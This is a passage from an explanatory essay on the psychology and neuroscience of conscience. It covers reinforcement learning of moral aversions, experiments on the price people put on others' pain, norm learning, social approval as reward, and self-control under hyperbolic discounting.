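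The benefit was stronger in boys. Among them, it was associated with how readily carers had responded to distress at 42 months, and carers' warmth did not explain it. This fits Bowlby's emphasis on whether somebody comes when a child cries. However, responsiveness was not randomly assigned, so the association may instead reflect that some boys were easier to comfort.

Many of the children assigned to stay in institutions left, because the researchers had a policy of not interfering with later placements. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12 the children had spent from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in an institution. This makes the groups harder to compare and probably makes foster care look less effective than it was. Some benefits nevertheless lasted. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among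 Adolescents* reports that those assigned to foster care were less irritable at 16, though this doesn't necessarily mean they were more considerate.

Because the children were assigned at random, the experiment shows that moving them into families helped them. But the foster children gained more conversation, play and attention as well as a devoted adult, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came through attachment. It also compared family care with severe neglect, so it provides little evidence about the difference between a fairly warm home and a very warm one.

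Learning may have been one of the other routes. The associative-learning study links early deprivation to trouble learning which things go together, and through that to social problems at about age 12. A child who is slow to connect an act with its consequences will get less guidance from a smile or a frown, even from someone they love.

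## Learning from reward and punishment not to harm others

Reinforcement learning means using the rewards and punishments that follow actions to learn which actions to choose. Churchland told Undark that people do this all the time. In her account, it is how a child who is attached to its parents learns to leave other children's toys alone.

In the simplest version, the learner stores a value V for each act, a running estimate of how good or bad the result will be. After each attempt it compares V with the actual result, r, and corrects V by a fraction α of the difference:

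V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the number on the right replaces the old V. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 0.2 and a four-year-old starts with no view about taking toys, so V is 0. Each time the child takes one, an adult disapproves, which the child experiences as −1. The first error is −1, so V falls by 0.2 to −0.2. The second time, the child partly expects disapproval, so the error is only −0.8 and V falls to −0.36. The third time, V falls to −0.488. Each scolding changes V less than the one before because the child expects it more. The child doesn't have to remember any particular scolding, and if adults stop disapproving, V gradually returns towards 0.

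This example leaves out the fun of having the toy. If that is worth 0.5 and adults notice only half the thefts, the average result is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the child has no reason to stop. A child who stores separate values for separate situations will learn to take toys only when no adult is there, because taking one is worth −0.5 in front of an adult and +0.5 otherwise. This resembles what Kochanska called situational compliance.

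Scolding also comes after the child has taken the toy, so the unease has to start earlier to prevent the act. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a method, temporal-difference learning, that treats a value already learned as if it were a reward or punishment. If taking someone's toy is now worth −0.488, walking up to the toy just before taking it acquires a value of 0.2 × −0.488, or about −0.1, although nobody has ever scolded the child for walking. With repetition the unease moves back to the first step. This could explain the hesitation before acting, which Churchland includes in conscience.

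### Juice and dopamine

Dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain behave much like the error term. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) describes recordings from macaques that saw a visual cue and then received juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the expected juice did not come, firing dropped below its usual rate. If the neurons simply signalled pleasure, they would have kept responding to the juice even when it was fully expected and so produced no prediction error.

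These monkeys got their juice without doing anything, so the recordings don't show how an act gains value. Experiments on rodents provide more direct evidence. When researchers used light to stimulate dopamine pathways just after an animal performed an action, the animal did it more often in the same situation. In people, brain scans show similar learning signals when the reward is another person's expression or approval.

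### Why another child's tears count

The learning rule describes how r changes V, but not why a crying child should make r negative. In the example, r was −1 because an adult disapproved, and disapproval hurts only a child who minds it. If nothing social were rewarding or painful in itself, parents could still train their children by giving them sweets or smacking them, but the children would learn only to avoid getting caught.

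The psychologist James Blair proposed that we find crying and frightened faces unpleasant without having to learn to, so acts that often cause them, such as hitting, become unpleasant too. He developed the idea to explain psychopathy, in which he thinks this process fails. Suppose a child values a toy at 0.5 and the crying of the child who loses it at −0.6. Taking the toy with no adult in the room is then worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The crying follows every theft, so it can deter the child even when a harsher punishment could be avoided.

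Blair's proposal explains restraint better than kindness. A child who merely disliked the sound of crying could leave the room, or take toys only from children who don't cry. Wanting the other child to feel better is a further motive, and the toddlers who fetched a stranger's clothes peg seem to have had a similar motive. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the social instincts Darwin described and cannot replace them.

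Learning may still strengthen or weaken such reactions. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that people's empathy for another person's pain changed after they watched others react with either more or less empathy. A learning model closely predicted the changes, though other explanations remain possible.

### The price of a stranger's pain

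The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes an experiment, published by Molly Crockett and colleagues in 2014, that measured how much another person's pain matters to adults. The researchers paired 160 adults anonymously and made one of each pair the decider. Alone at a computer, the decider made 150 to 160 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the other person in the other half. The researchers matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold, kept the choices secret and carried out one of them at the end.

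On average, deciders paid 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. They also hesitated longer when the shocks were for the stranger.

These prices are low. One choice was between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. At 50p a shock, an average decider would want £1.50 to give the stranger three more shocks, and so would accept the extra £5. The deciders were also less generous when only money was involved, giving on average 20 per cent of their winnings to charity.

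Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that people care more about strangers' pain than their own. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) found the same reluctance to profit from another's pain, but people were also less willing to suffer for someone else's profit than for their own. In *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015), people divided shocks between themselves and another person, and only 15 of 47 kept more than half of the shocks for themselves. More than half of Crockett's deciders had given the other person's pain more weight than their own, perhaps because they specifically disliked making money from it.

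People's choices also depend on who would be harmed. In *Social discounting of pain* (2020), participants who had to choose between pain for themselves and pain for someone else chose pain for the other person 40 per cent of the time when that person was the one closest to them, and 57 per cent of the time when that person was the 45th closest.

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, tested whether the extra concern for others depends on making a profit. They describe the attraction of the more painful option as

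ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to pain. Someone who breaks even at 50p a shock has a κ of one third. When 80 people chose between sums they could gain, κ was higher for another person's shocks than for their own. When they chose between sums they would lose, the difference disappeared. Shocking someone to avoid a loss apparently feels less like exploiting them than shocking them for a profit, although the victim's pain is the same.

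In a second study, an oxytocin nasal spray restored the difference for losses. Zhang and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which strengthens the result, but after the failure of the trust experiments, the study needs to be repeated in a much larger group.

In all these experiments, the victim's pain is only part of what people weigh. They also seem to object to the act of profiting from pain, and there is a theory of how an act could come to feel wrong apart from its results.

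### Habit and foresight

An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, takes the rat out of the box, feeds it until it wants no more and puts it back. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the food, because pressing has been rewarded so often that the act itself has a high value. This is model-free choice, which means choosing an act by its stored value. Under other conditions, the rat stops pressing, as it should if it knows that the lever brings food. This is model-based choice, which means using a mental model of how things work to work out an act's likely consequences.

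Model-based choice adapts at once when circumstances change, but it takes effort, and the number of possibilities to consider soon becomes unmanageable. Model-free choice only requires comparing a few stored numbers, but it goes wrong when an act that is usually bad would do good.

Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, independently proposed that both kinds of choice shape moral judgement. Model-free learning attaches value to acts, such as pushing someone, and model-based reasoning attaches it to outcomes, such as deaths. They applied this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you act. Most people would flip a switch to send it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but few would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Counting deaths favours acting in both cases. But from childhood, pushing people has led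 to tears and scolding, while flipping switches usually has not. The two evaluations therefore conflict over the push but not over the switch.

Based on this explanation, Cushman expects people to condemn pushing a man with one's hands more than pushing him with one's buttocks, even if the contact and force are equal, because only the first is a typical way to hurt someone. This prediction would be easy to test.

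Model-free learning might also help explain why most people think killing someone by poison is worse than letting them die by withholding the antidote. It mainly stores values for the actions available in a situation, and much less for doing nothing, so only the act of poisoning would trigger a previously learned aversion.

### Harm as a means

Physical contact explains only part of how people judge these cases. People judge dropping the large man onto the track through a trapdoor, opened by a switch, less harshly than pushing him, but more harshly than diverting the trolley onto a side track where he happens to be standing. His death is the means of saving the five in the trapdoor case but a side effect in the side-track case. Mikhail and Hauser attribute this distinction to an inborn principle.

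Cushman suggests that people learn to distinguish dropping the man from diverting the trolley. Plans that include the step "harm a person" have usually turned out badly, and a plan to drop the man includes that step, while a plan to divert the trolley does not.

Crockett's explanation relies on a third process, a fixed reflex of drawing back from anything unpleasant, which she thinks can cut short a train of thought as well as a movement. If each life counts as 1, acting is worth 5 − 1 = 4 whether the man is on the side track or over the trapdoor. When he is on the side track, his death and the rescue lie on separate branches of thought, so a person who cuts off the branch leading to his death values acting at 5. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only because he dies, so a person who stops thinking at his death never reaches the rescue and values acting at 0.

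The two explanations could predict different choices if the trapdoor would save more people. If it would save fifty, the benefit should more easily outweigh the penalty that Cushman describes. The reflex that Crockett describes would make the larger number matter less, because people would stop considering the action before they thought about how many it would save.

Crockett warns against treating rule-following morality as simply model-free. A person has to work out that the trapdoor will kill before any reflex can respond to the death, and she attributes this reasoning to the model-based system. She notes that her theory also fits findings that raising serotonin levels and putting people under stress each make them less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Both findings were already known when she wrote, so the theory explains them only after the fact.

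### Pretend violence

If acts carry their own value, an act that usually causes harm should feel bad even when everyone knows it is harmless. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 108 volunteers. One group hit an experimenter's false leg with a hammer, smashed his rubber hand with a rock, fired a disabled gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third performed similar but innocent actions, such as slicing a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels tightened, a common response to threat.

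In the minute before each act, resistance to blood flow rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in the innocent group. The difference appeared even before the first act. Cushman and colleagues argue that if people were reacting to an imagined injury, watching the violence should have affected them as much as performing it.

That argument depends on watchers imagining the injury as vividly as someone who has been holding the gun for a minute. Performers may also have worried about how they looked to others. Although their bodies reacted more, they reported no worse a mood afterwards than the watchers did. The study lost physiological data from 33 people because of equipment faults and other problems, so the averages rest on fewer volunteers than it recruited.

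Cushman and colleagues see a danger in this kind of aversion. Signing an order for torture looks and feels like signing any other document, so it may not cause any unease.

### Wrongs that nobody has practised

Hardly any of the volunteers can have shot someone before, so they can't have learned their aversion from the consequences of doing so. Cushman answers that people also learn by watching others and by being told. People will sweat at a signal if they have seen someone else get a shock after it, or have only heard that a shock will follow. Films could therefore teach people to dread firing a gun at a face. Crockett adds that people might also learn by imagination, with the model-based system running through possible acts and the model-free system storing the results.

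This makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any aversion could have come from something a person once saw, heard or imagined. It also creates a problem for the explanation of the trolley cases. If imagining a death can make an act feel wrong, then imagining the death of the man on the side track should make flipping the switch feel wrong. A defender could reply that people have seen thousands of pushes and shootings but hardly any fatal switches. If so, railway signallers, who have spent years dreading a wrong switch, should be more reluctant than other people to divert the trolley.

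### Learning on someone else's behalf

Unlike studies of trolley judgements, some experiments try to observe people as they learn. In Lockwood, Apps and colleagues' *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), people in a brain scanner learned by trial and error which pictures tended to bring rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. They learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. The effect of a lower learning rate (α) grows over repeated rewards. After three rewards worth 1, a learner starting from zero values the picture at 0.488 if α is 0.2, but at only 0.271 if α is 0.1.

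More empathic people learned faster when the rewards went to someone else. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors only when the reward was for the other person. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* (2021), however, found that more empathic young people made better choices for others but had lower learning rates. Slower learning can be better when rewards depend partly on chance, because it keeps people from overreacting to the latest result.

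Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used electric shocks instead of rewards. In the first step of each trial, a person chose between two pictures, each of which led to one coloured zone about 70 per cent of the time and to another zone otherwise. In the second step, the person made another choice within that zone and saw whether it resulted in a shock. The shocks were for the person choosing in some blocks and for a stranger in others, and each recipient received a tenth of their shocks at the end.

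Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone but this time leads to yellow, where there is a shock. A model-free learner notes only that A ended in a shock, and switches to picture B. A model-based learner reasons that the shock came from the yellow zone, which B usually leads to, and stays with A.

Lockwood and colleagues analysed 9,792 choices made by 36 people, who used a mixture of both methods. On a scale from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based, they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference arose because they were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt them, even when planning would have led them to keep it.

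One explanation is that avoiding harm to others is important enough to become automatic. Another is that people are unwilling to make the effort to plan for a stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think a lack of effort is unlikely, because it should also have changed people's choices after trials without a shock, and those choices didn't change. But planning brought no fewer shocks than habit in this task, so people had little reason to make the effort for either recipient.

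In Huang, Du and Zhen's *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026), planning did earn more points. Ninety-two adults chose spaceships that took them to planets where they earned points, which the researchers turned into money for the player or for an anonymous future participant. Players earned an average of 662 points for themselves and 624 for the other person. When playing for the other person, they planned less and their model-free learning was slower. The drop in planning was smaller in people who generally gave more weight to others' interests. Effort therefore matters at least when money is at stake, and it may have played some part in the shock experiment. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no such drop, but in that study the other person was in the room, judging the player's performance.

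The 2020 experiment gave Cushman's moral theory mixed support. People who objected more strongly to harming one person to help several tended to rely more on model-free learning when a stranger's pain was at stake (correlation 0.37, 95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.62). But model-free learners' judgements followed how much suffering an act caused, whereas the theory implies that they should condemn acts that feel horrible to perform, whatever the result. Lockwood and colleagues reply that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes. That is true, but it means that their task measured reactions to the last shock, while the theory concerns an old aversion that persists when no harm follows.

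A good fit doesn't prove that the brain uses the learning rule. Researchers compare a limited set of models, and the best of them may still be wrong. In two-step tasks, someone who plans with an unusual idea of how the task works can look model-free, as Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge. Brain scans can't reliably separate the two methods either, because their prediction errors are correlated and appear in the same region. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, add that the evidence for two separate systems is good for rewards but much less clear for avoiding punishment, which is what the child with the toy has to learn. The shock task also took only about 45 minutes and used arbitrary pictures, so it can't show whether years of tears and scolding made pushing feel wrong.

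## How children and adults acquire the norms of their group

When a child snatches a toy, the other child's crying may act as a punishment without anyone having to teach it. Children also learn rules whose violation makes nobody cry. If a boy's family forbids hats at dinner, he will in time take his off without thinking and tell his younger brother to do the same, even though the rule serves no need of his own.

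Fear of a scolding explains some of this obedience. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but stays under 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she knows there are no police on the road, she speeds up. Kelly calls a norm followed for this kind of reason an incentivised norm. A person who has internalised a norm keeps to it even when the incentive disappears. People can also know a rule without feeling any pull to follow it, as a scholar may know every custom of ancient Sparta. So the boy must have done more than learn the rule about hats.

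### A mental system for norms

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit two mechanisms specialised for norms. The first detects signs that a norm is in force, such as a father's anger at a hat, and infers the rule. The second stores the rule, detects violations, and makes the person want to obey the rule for its own sake and punish violators. The rules themselves come from the group, so one society can require hats and another forbid them. Unlike Mikhail and Hauser, Sripada and Stich claimed only that the mechanisms are inborn, and left open whether any moral principles are.

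Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, sets out the evidence supporters of this view rely on. Every known society has norms, and children start enforcing them early. Three-year-olds who have watched an adult use an object in one way will protest when a puppet uses it differently, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" Six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone for an unequal division between two other people. Adults cooperate with strangers in anonymous games they play only once, and they pay to punish players who cheated somebody else.

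Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks this evidence shows much less than the people who cite it suppose. All societies face similar problems of cooperation, so they could have used general intelligence to reach similar solutions. The importance of norms doesn't show that we evolved a mechanism for them, because reading is important too, and writing is too recent for us to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Early development would point to inheritance only if children had no chance to learn the behaviour first, and they have many such chances. Adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and tone of voice. For example, when Western parents talk through a picture book with their children, they mention fairness more often as a reason to help members of one's own group than as a reason to help outsiders.

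Throughout life, people confuse what is common with what is required. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate dubious acts, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they thought them. This confusion suggests that people don't have a mechanism devoted to what is required, since such a mechanism ought to keep the two separate.

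Defenders of an inherited mechanism for learning norms could answer that common behaviour is often also required, so the mechanism might reasonably treat how people behave as a clue to what they demand of others. Heyes replies that this is a fudge unless someone specifies the conditions in which mistaking common behaviour for required behaviour used to be an advantage. Her evidence is strong against a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the mind, but weaker against an inherited one that uses whatever clues are available.

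The claim that humans have a special motive to punish has lost support. In the laboratory, adults pay to punish even when the offender will never know about it, so they can't simply be trying to teach the offender a lesson. But outside the laboratory, when nobody is watching, people in Western countries seldom make a sacrifice to punish someone who has wronged a stranger. People in small-scale societies rarely make such a sacrifice unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Laboratory games may exaggerate the motive because the experimenter is always watching.

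Heyes adds that other animals punish too: dominant chimpanzees punish those that steal their food, and laboratory rodents will work for the chance to fight. But this is retaliation by the injured party, which requires no norm. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, notes that evidence of apes punishing on behalf of a third party is still hard to find. The other signs of norms in chimpanzees are also weak. Females that move to a new group adopt its way of cracking nuts, but this may simply reflect chimpanzees' tendency to copy influential companions. Chimpanzees looked longer at videos of infant killing than at videos of aggression towards adults, but with one exception they did not reliably become upset, which suggests curiosity more than disapproval. Enforcing a rule on someone else's behalf may therefore be uniquely human, whether it came from genes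 or from culture.

### Learning to think in rules

In Heyes's account, norm-following begins with learning processes that many animals share. Her example is a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. The child first does it for the smiles and attention, and with repetition it becomes a habit. Standing up in that setting also becomes pleasant in itself, because the sensation has so often accompanied the smiles. Ordinary reward learning can therefore produce obedience that no longer depends on reward, which Sripada and Stich thought only a specialised mechanism could do.

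Her even simpler explanation of early enforcement is that people and other animals like what is familiar, and unexpected events make them uneasy. A child is therefore friendlier to someone who behaves in the usual way than to someone who behaves oddly. This rewards normal behaviour and punishes abnormal behaviour, even though the child knows no rule and isn't trying to teach anyone.

Later, and increasingly from middle childhood, children also think explicitly about what others expect and what is allowed. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", meaning a way of thinking that people learn from one another, as they learn to read. In her view, children learn through conversation the rule about hats, how to think about rules in general, and how to interpret a vague discomfort as guilt or shame.

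Heyes thinks the three-year-olds in the puppet experiments protest because the puppet's action is unfamiliar, and because they have learned that words like "No!" and "Stop!" change what others do. She points out that the children had seen the adult perform the action only once, with no sign that anyone approved of it, which is a poor basis for inferring a rule. She proposes rewarding some children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, these children should later protest when the puppet copies the adult. If the protests come from an inherited grasp of norms, the rewards should make little difference.

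Even this test might be inconclusive, because a learner who infers rules from other people's reactions could take the rewards as evidence of a new rule, "do the opposite", and protest in the same way.

Comparisons between cultures show that experience affects when children acquire norms. By the age of three, Chinese children favour a person they have seen helping someone else, whereas German children do so at five. Children aged 10 to 15 improved more at reasoning about moral dilemmas when their parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood them. These are correlations, and the dilemma tests measure how people talk about morality, so discussing it would be expected to improve scores.

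A common objection to Heyes is that if thinking in norms was so useful, selection should have favoured children who needed less teaching, until the ability became inborn. She answers with research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but people seem to learn and unlearn a fear of snakes by the same process they use for anything else. On her account, selection changed what people notice but not how they learn. She thinks it also made infants attend to faces and voices and made humans more sensitive to social rewards. This inheritance is close to Darwin's social instinct. Heyes and her opponents therefore agree that people inherit social motives, but disagree about whether they also inherit anything specifically for norms.

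### Approval as a reward

People might learn norms mostly through social approval, without a special mechanism or a gadget. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval acted as reward and punishment early in human history, when people may have had only grunts and cries to express them. A norm here means only a regularity in behaviour.

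On this account, approval and disapproval make learning safer and easier. Someone who learns from experience that a mushroom is poisonous may die, whereas a scolded child is only upset. A crop fails months after the mistake that caused it, and the seed or the weather could equally be to blame, but a farmer can frown as soon as a child drops the kernels in the wrong place. The frown is a sanction, a response that leaves a person worse off for breaking a norm.

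A child can learn from a farmer's approval only if the farmer wants the child to succeed, since a rival could frown at good technique. Approval is a reliable guide only where people's interests largely coincide, as they do between parents and children. The argument also applies to early group hunts, where everyone could see who took too much and had a reason to object.

If approval is an ordinary reward, disagreeing with other people should produce the same kind of prediction error as missing an expected payment. Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) tested this in a brain scanner in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*. Participants judged how attractive faces were, learned what a group thought, and tended to adjust their judgements towards the group's. When the group disagreed with them, the response resembled a prediction error in the rostral cingulate zone, towards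 the front of the brain's inner surface, and in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. A larger response predicted a later change of opinion, and people with larger responses in the striatum conformed more.

Heyes cites a more recent study in which learning what a group preferred and learning which of two boxes gave more points depended on the same dopamine mechanisms. This supports the idea that people learn about groups through general learning mechanisms. But a preference for certain faces is not a norm, because people don't punish others for having different preferences. People may also have changed their ratings of the faces because they took the group's opinion as information, without caring whether the group approved of them.

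Reinforcement explains why people obey norms better than it explains why they enforce them. Experiments have found that people exposed to institutions that effectively punish stinginess become more generous in economic games, but no more inclined to punish stingy players. This is what one would expect if the institutions had trained a habit of giving rather than a belief that giving is right, since someone with that belief should also object when others don't give.

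### Praise and blame as messages

A parent might praise a child each time the child puts a block in the toy box. A child who understands the praise as showing what the parent wants will just put away the next block. But if the child wanted only praise, the best plan would be to keep taking the same block out and putting it back. To prevent this, the parent would have to scold every removal as strongly as they praised every return, so that the child gained nothing overall by repeating the two.

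*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments that tested what kind of learner people assume they are teaching. Participants trained virtual animals, judging single actions in the first experiment and a learner's progress over time in the second. Their feedback fitted a learner that treats praise and blame as comments on its actions better than one that tries to collect as much reward as possible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

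People seem to think of punishment this way too. Across the four experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it got the message across, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. They also expected offenders to learn more when the point of the punishment was easier to work out.

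If children understand a frown as a message, that could explain how they learn some norms so quickly. Reinforcement takes many frowns, but a child who understands the message can learn the whole rule from one. However, the experiments mostly concern what teachers expect, and they don't show that a four-year-old learns from a frown any differently than from touching a hot stove. Understanding the message also gives a child no reason to obey unless the child already cares what the parent wants.

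### Why approval might feel good

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed an inherited brain circuit that would make people care, and he hopes to apply this work to machines. He thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain our inborn drives but can't understand a thought such as "my aunt thinks I'm rude". The cortex can, but it has to learn all its concepts from scratch. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) starts from the question of how a thought in the cortex sets off an inborn reaction.

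He suggests that when you notice another person, your brain briefly stops attending to signals from your own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents during that fraction of a second is then one you associate with the other person, and the inborn circuit can treat it as theirs. The circuit turns their apparent pleasure or displeasure into a reward or punishment for you. Roughly,

reward = a × f × p

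where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. Suppose a is 0.5 and someone is crying, so that p is −1. If that person is a friend (f = 1), you get −0.5, which feels bad. If it is an enemy (f = −1), you get +0.5, which feels good. Byrnes thinks that people who bring us good things tend to become friends in this sense, but he leaves most of what controls the setting to other instincts.

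*Social drives 1* describes four kinds of reward that come from a shared circuit. "Sympathy reward" comes from a friend's happiness, and "approval reward" from a friend's good feelings about you. The other two come from seeing enemies suffer and from provoking them. Approval reward needs no separate circuit, because the shared one responds most strongly when somebody looks you in the eye or calls out to you, when that person is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want your aunt to be happy and to be pleased with you.

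Imagination can set off the same reactions. People are afraid when they hear that there is a spider behind them, even though they can't see it, because the inborn fear has become linked to the thought of spiders. Byrnes argues that picturing a friend's approval similarly produces a faint reward, which we sometimes call pride. A teenager in baggy jeans may feel it while walking alone, with only a dim sense of what friends would say. Byrnes guesses that some people picture such approval 10,000 times a day.

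On this account, people come to enjoy whatever their friends and idols admire, even if it is of no use to them. That would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the norms of 40-year-olds. It would also explain why people sometimes follow norms in private, though Byrnes expects this motivation to be weaker when a person is sure that nobody will find out.

The circuit is a conjecture. Nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or enemy, and Byrnes calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Rats will free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits the theory, but he admits that they might just find a happy squeak rewarding. Some people also crave approval without being very compassionate, which is harder to explain if a single circuit produces both. *Neuroscience of human social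 instincts* attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to seek approval. This is possible, but it means that the theory can't easily be tested by checking whether compassion and the desire for approval rise and fall together.

### How punishment gets started

One reader objected that the approval people earn by enforcing norms can't explain why anybody began to enforce them. Once people know that others punish what they dislike, scolding a liar shows that you value honesty, and honest people will approve. But if nobody had ever punished anyone, scolding a liar wouldn't show this and would earn no approval. Sympathy for victims might explain why people first punished harmful acts, but not why they mock each other's clothes, which harm no one.

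Byrnes replied that enforcement could have developed in two steps. In the first, anger comes from ordinary conflicts of interest and involves no norm. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. In the second step, everybody has noticed that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, so anger has become a sign of a person's preferences. For example, Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans, and Ella turns up in tight ones. If Carol mocks Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol likes baggy jeans too, and Carol enjoys the thought of Doris's approval.

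The reader found this plausible, and it fits the evidence that people seldom pay to punish strangers when nobody is watching. The first step is the weak point, because Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail how a rival over dinner becomes an enemy.

### The feeling that one should

In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2020) define a "sense of should" as a felt obligation to do what others expect, without aiming at any reward. For example, people stifle a cough in a quiet hallway or wait until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet, though hardly anyone would think worse of them if they didn't. They argue that this obligation differs from the pursuit of a good reputation, since nonconformists are often popular and breaking a norm can win approval. Here they follow Adam Smith, who distinguished the desire for approval from the desire to be what people ought to approve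 of. The sense of should also differs from moral conviction, which may require telling a painful truth that nobody expects to hear.

Their explanation relies on the energy the brain uses to process surprises. Suppose Amelia surprises Bob. He revises his picture of her and starts to behave differently, and because she can't foresee exactly how, he now surprises her. The cost to Amelia therefore rises with

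|b − p|

where b is what she does and p is what Bob predicts she will do. If he expects her to greet him, take off her hat and sit down, and she does everything except take off the hat, the mismatch is 1. Bob doesn't need to punish her or even disapprove. Amelia learns that defying expectations makes other people harder to predict, and she begins to feel uneasy beforehand. This unease is the sense of should.

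The theory explains why people confuse what is common with what is required, because both the pull to conform and the unease at not conforming come from people's predictions. It also implies that these feelings should develop gradually, since a child must first learn to work out what others expect.

However, the argument depends on Bob's reaction being hard to foresee, and Theriault and colleagues concede that it sometimes isn't. A boy who wears his hat to dinner every night knows what his father will say. Wanting his father's approval gives him a much better reason to feel uneasy than saving energy by avoiding surprises. Their model also assumes a link between surprise and energy use, and they say its exact form is unknown.

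The motive to avoid surprising others and the motive to win their approval should conflict when people expect someone to behave badly. If everyone in the nursery expects a certain four-year-old to snatch toys, the child would surprise them by leaving the toys alone. On Theriault and colleagues' account, the child should therefore feel some pressure to keep snatching, whereas a child who wants approval should feel pressure to stop. An experimenter could create the same conflict in adults by telling them that the other players in a game expect them to be stingy but would like them to be generous.

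## Self-control and acting on a norm against temptation

Self-control means acting on a standard or a longer-term aim against a stronger immediate impulse. A four-year-old can know that snatching is forbidden, want the other children's approval, and still snatch a toy. The toy is within reach now, while the approval comes later, if at all. Which desire is stronger can change over time, so the impulse that is stronger now need not win.

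### How delay changes what people want

Psychologists often describe the pull of a future reward with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k is how steeply the person discounts delay. Suppose a man is looking after some cash for a friend. Spending it tonight is worth 4 to him. Handing it back in two days, and keeping the friend, is worth 10. If k is 1 per day (far steeper than most adults' discounting of money, but easy to work with), the friendship is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, tonight, so he spends the cash.

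Five days earlier he would have chosen to return the money, because spending it was then worth 4/6, about 0.67, and returning it was worth 10/8, or 1.25. He could have sincerely promised to give it back. On these numbers his preference changes only eight hours before he gets the chance to spend the money.

This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve. If each day of delay instead removed the same fraction of a reward's value, the ratio between the two values would never change, and he would not change his mind just because time had passed. Remorse, as Darwin describes it, involves a similar change of view, but after the act.

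Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green found such a reversal in pigeons in 1972. When the birds could have two seconds' access to grain at once or four seconds' access after a short wait, they nearly always took the smaller reward. But when they could choose early enough, most of them pecked a key that removed the smaller reward and left only the larger one. Removing a tempting option while you still prefer to be without it is called precommitment. Odysseus did this when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The man with the cash could do it by asking his sister to lock the money away.

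Rules can work without physical restraint or another person's help. George Ainslie, the psychiatrist who did most to develop this theory, argued that a person who follows a rule decides many similar cases at once. Suppose the friend leaves cash with the man every week, and the man believes that if he spends it tonight, he will also spend it in each of the next two weeks. Spending the money all three times is worth 4 + 0.5 + 0.27 = 4.77 to him, and returning it all three times is worth 3.33 + 1 + 0.59 = 4.92. He now slightly prefers to return the money, though tonight's temptation is as large as before. The rule stops working as soon as he convinces himself that tonight is an exception.

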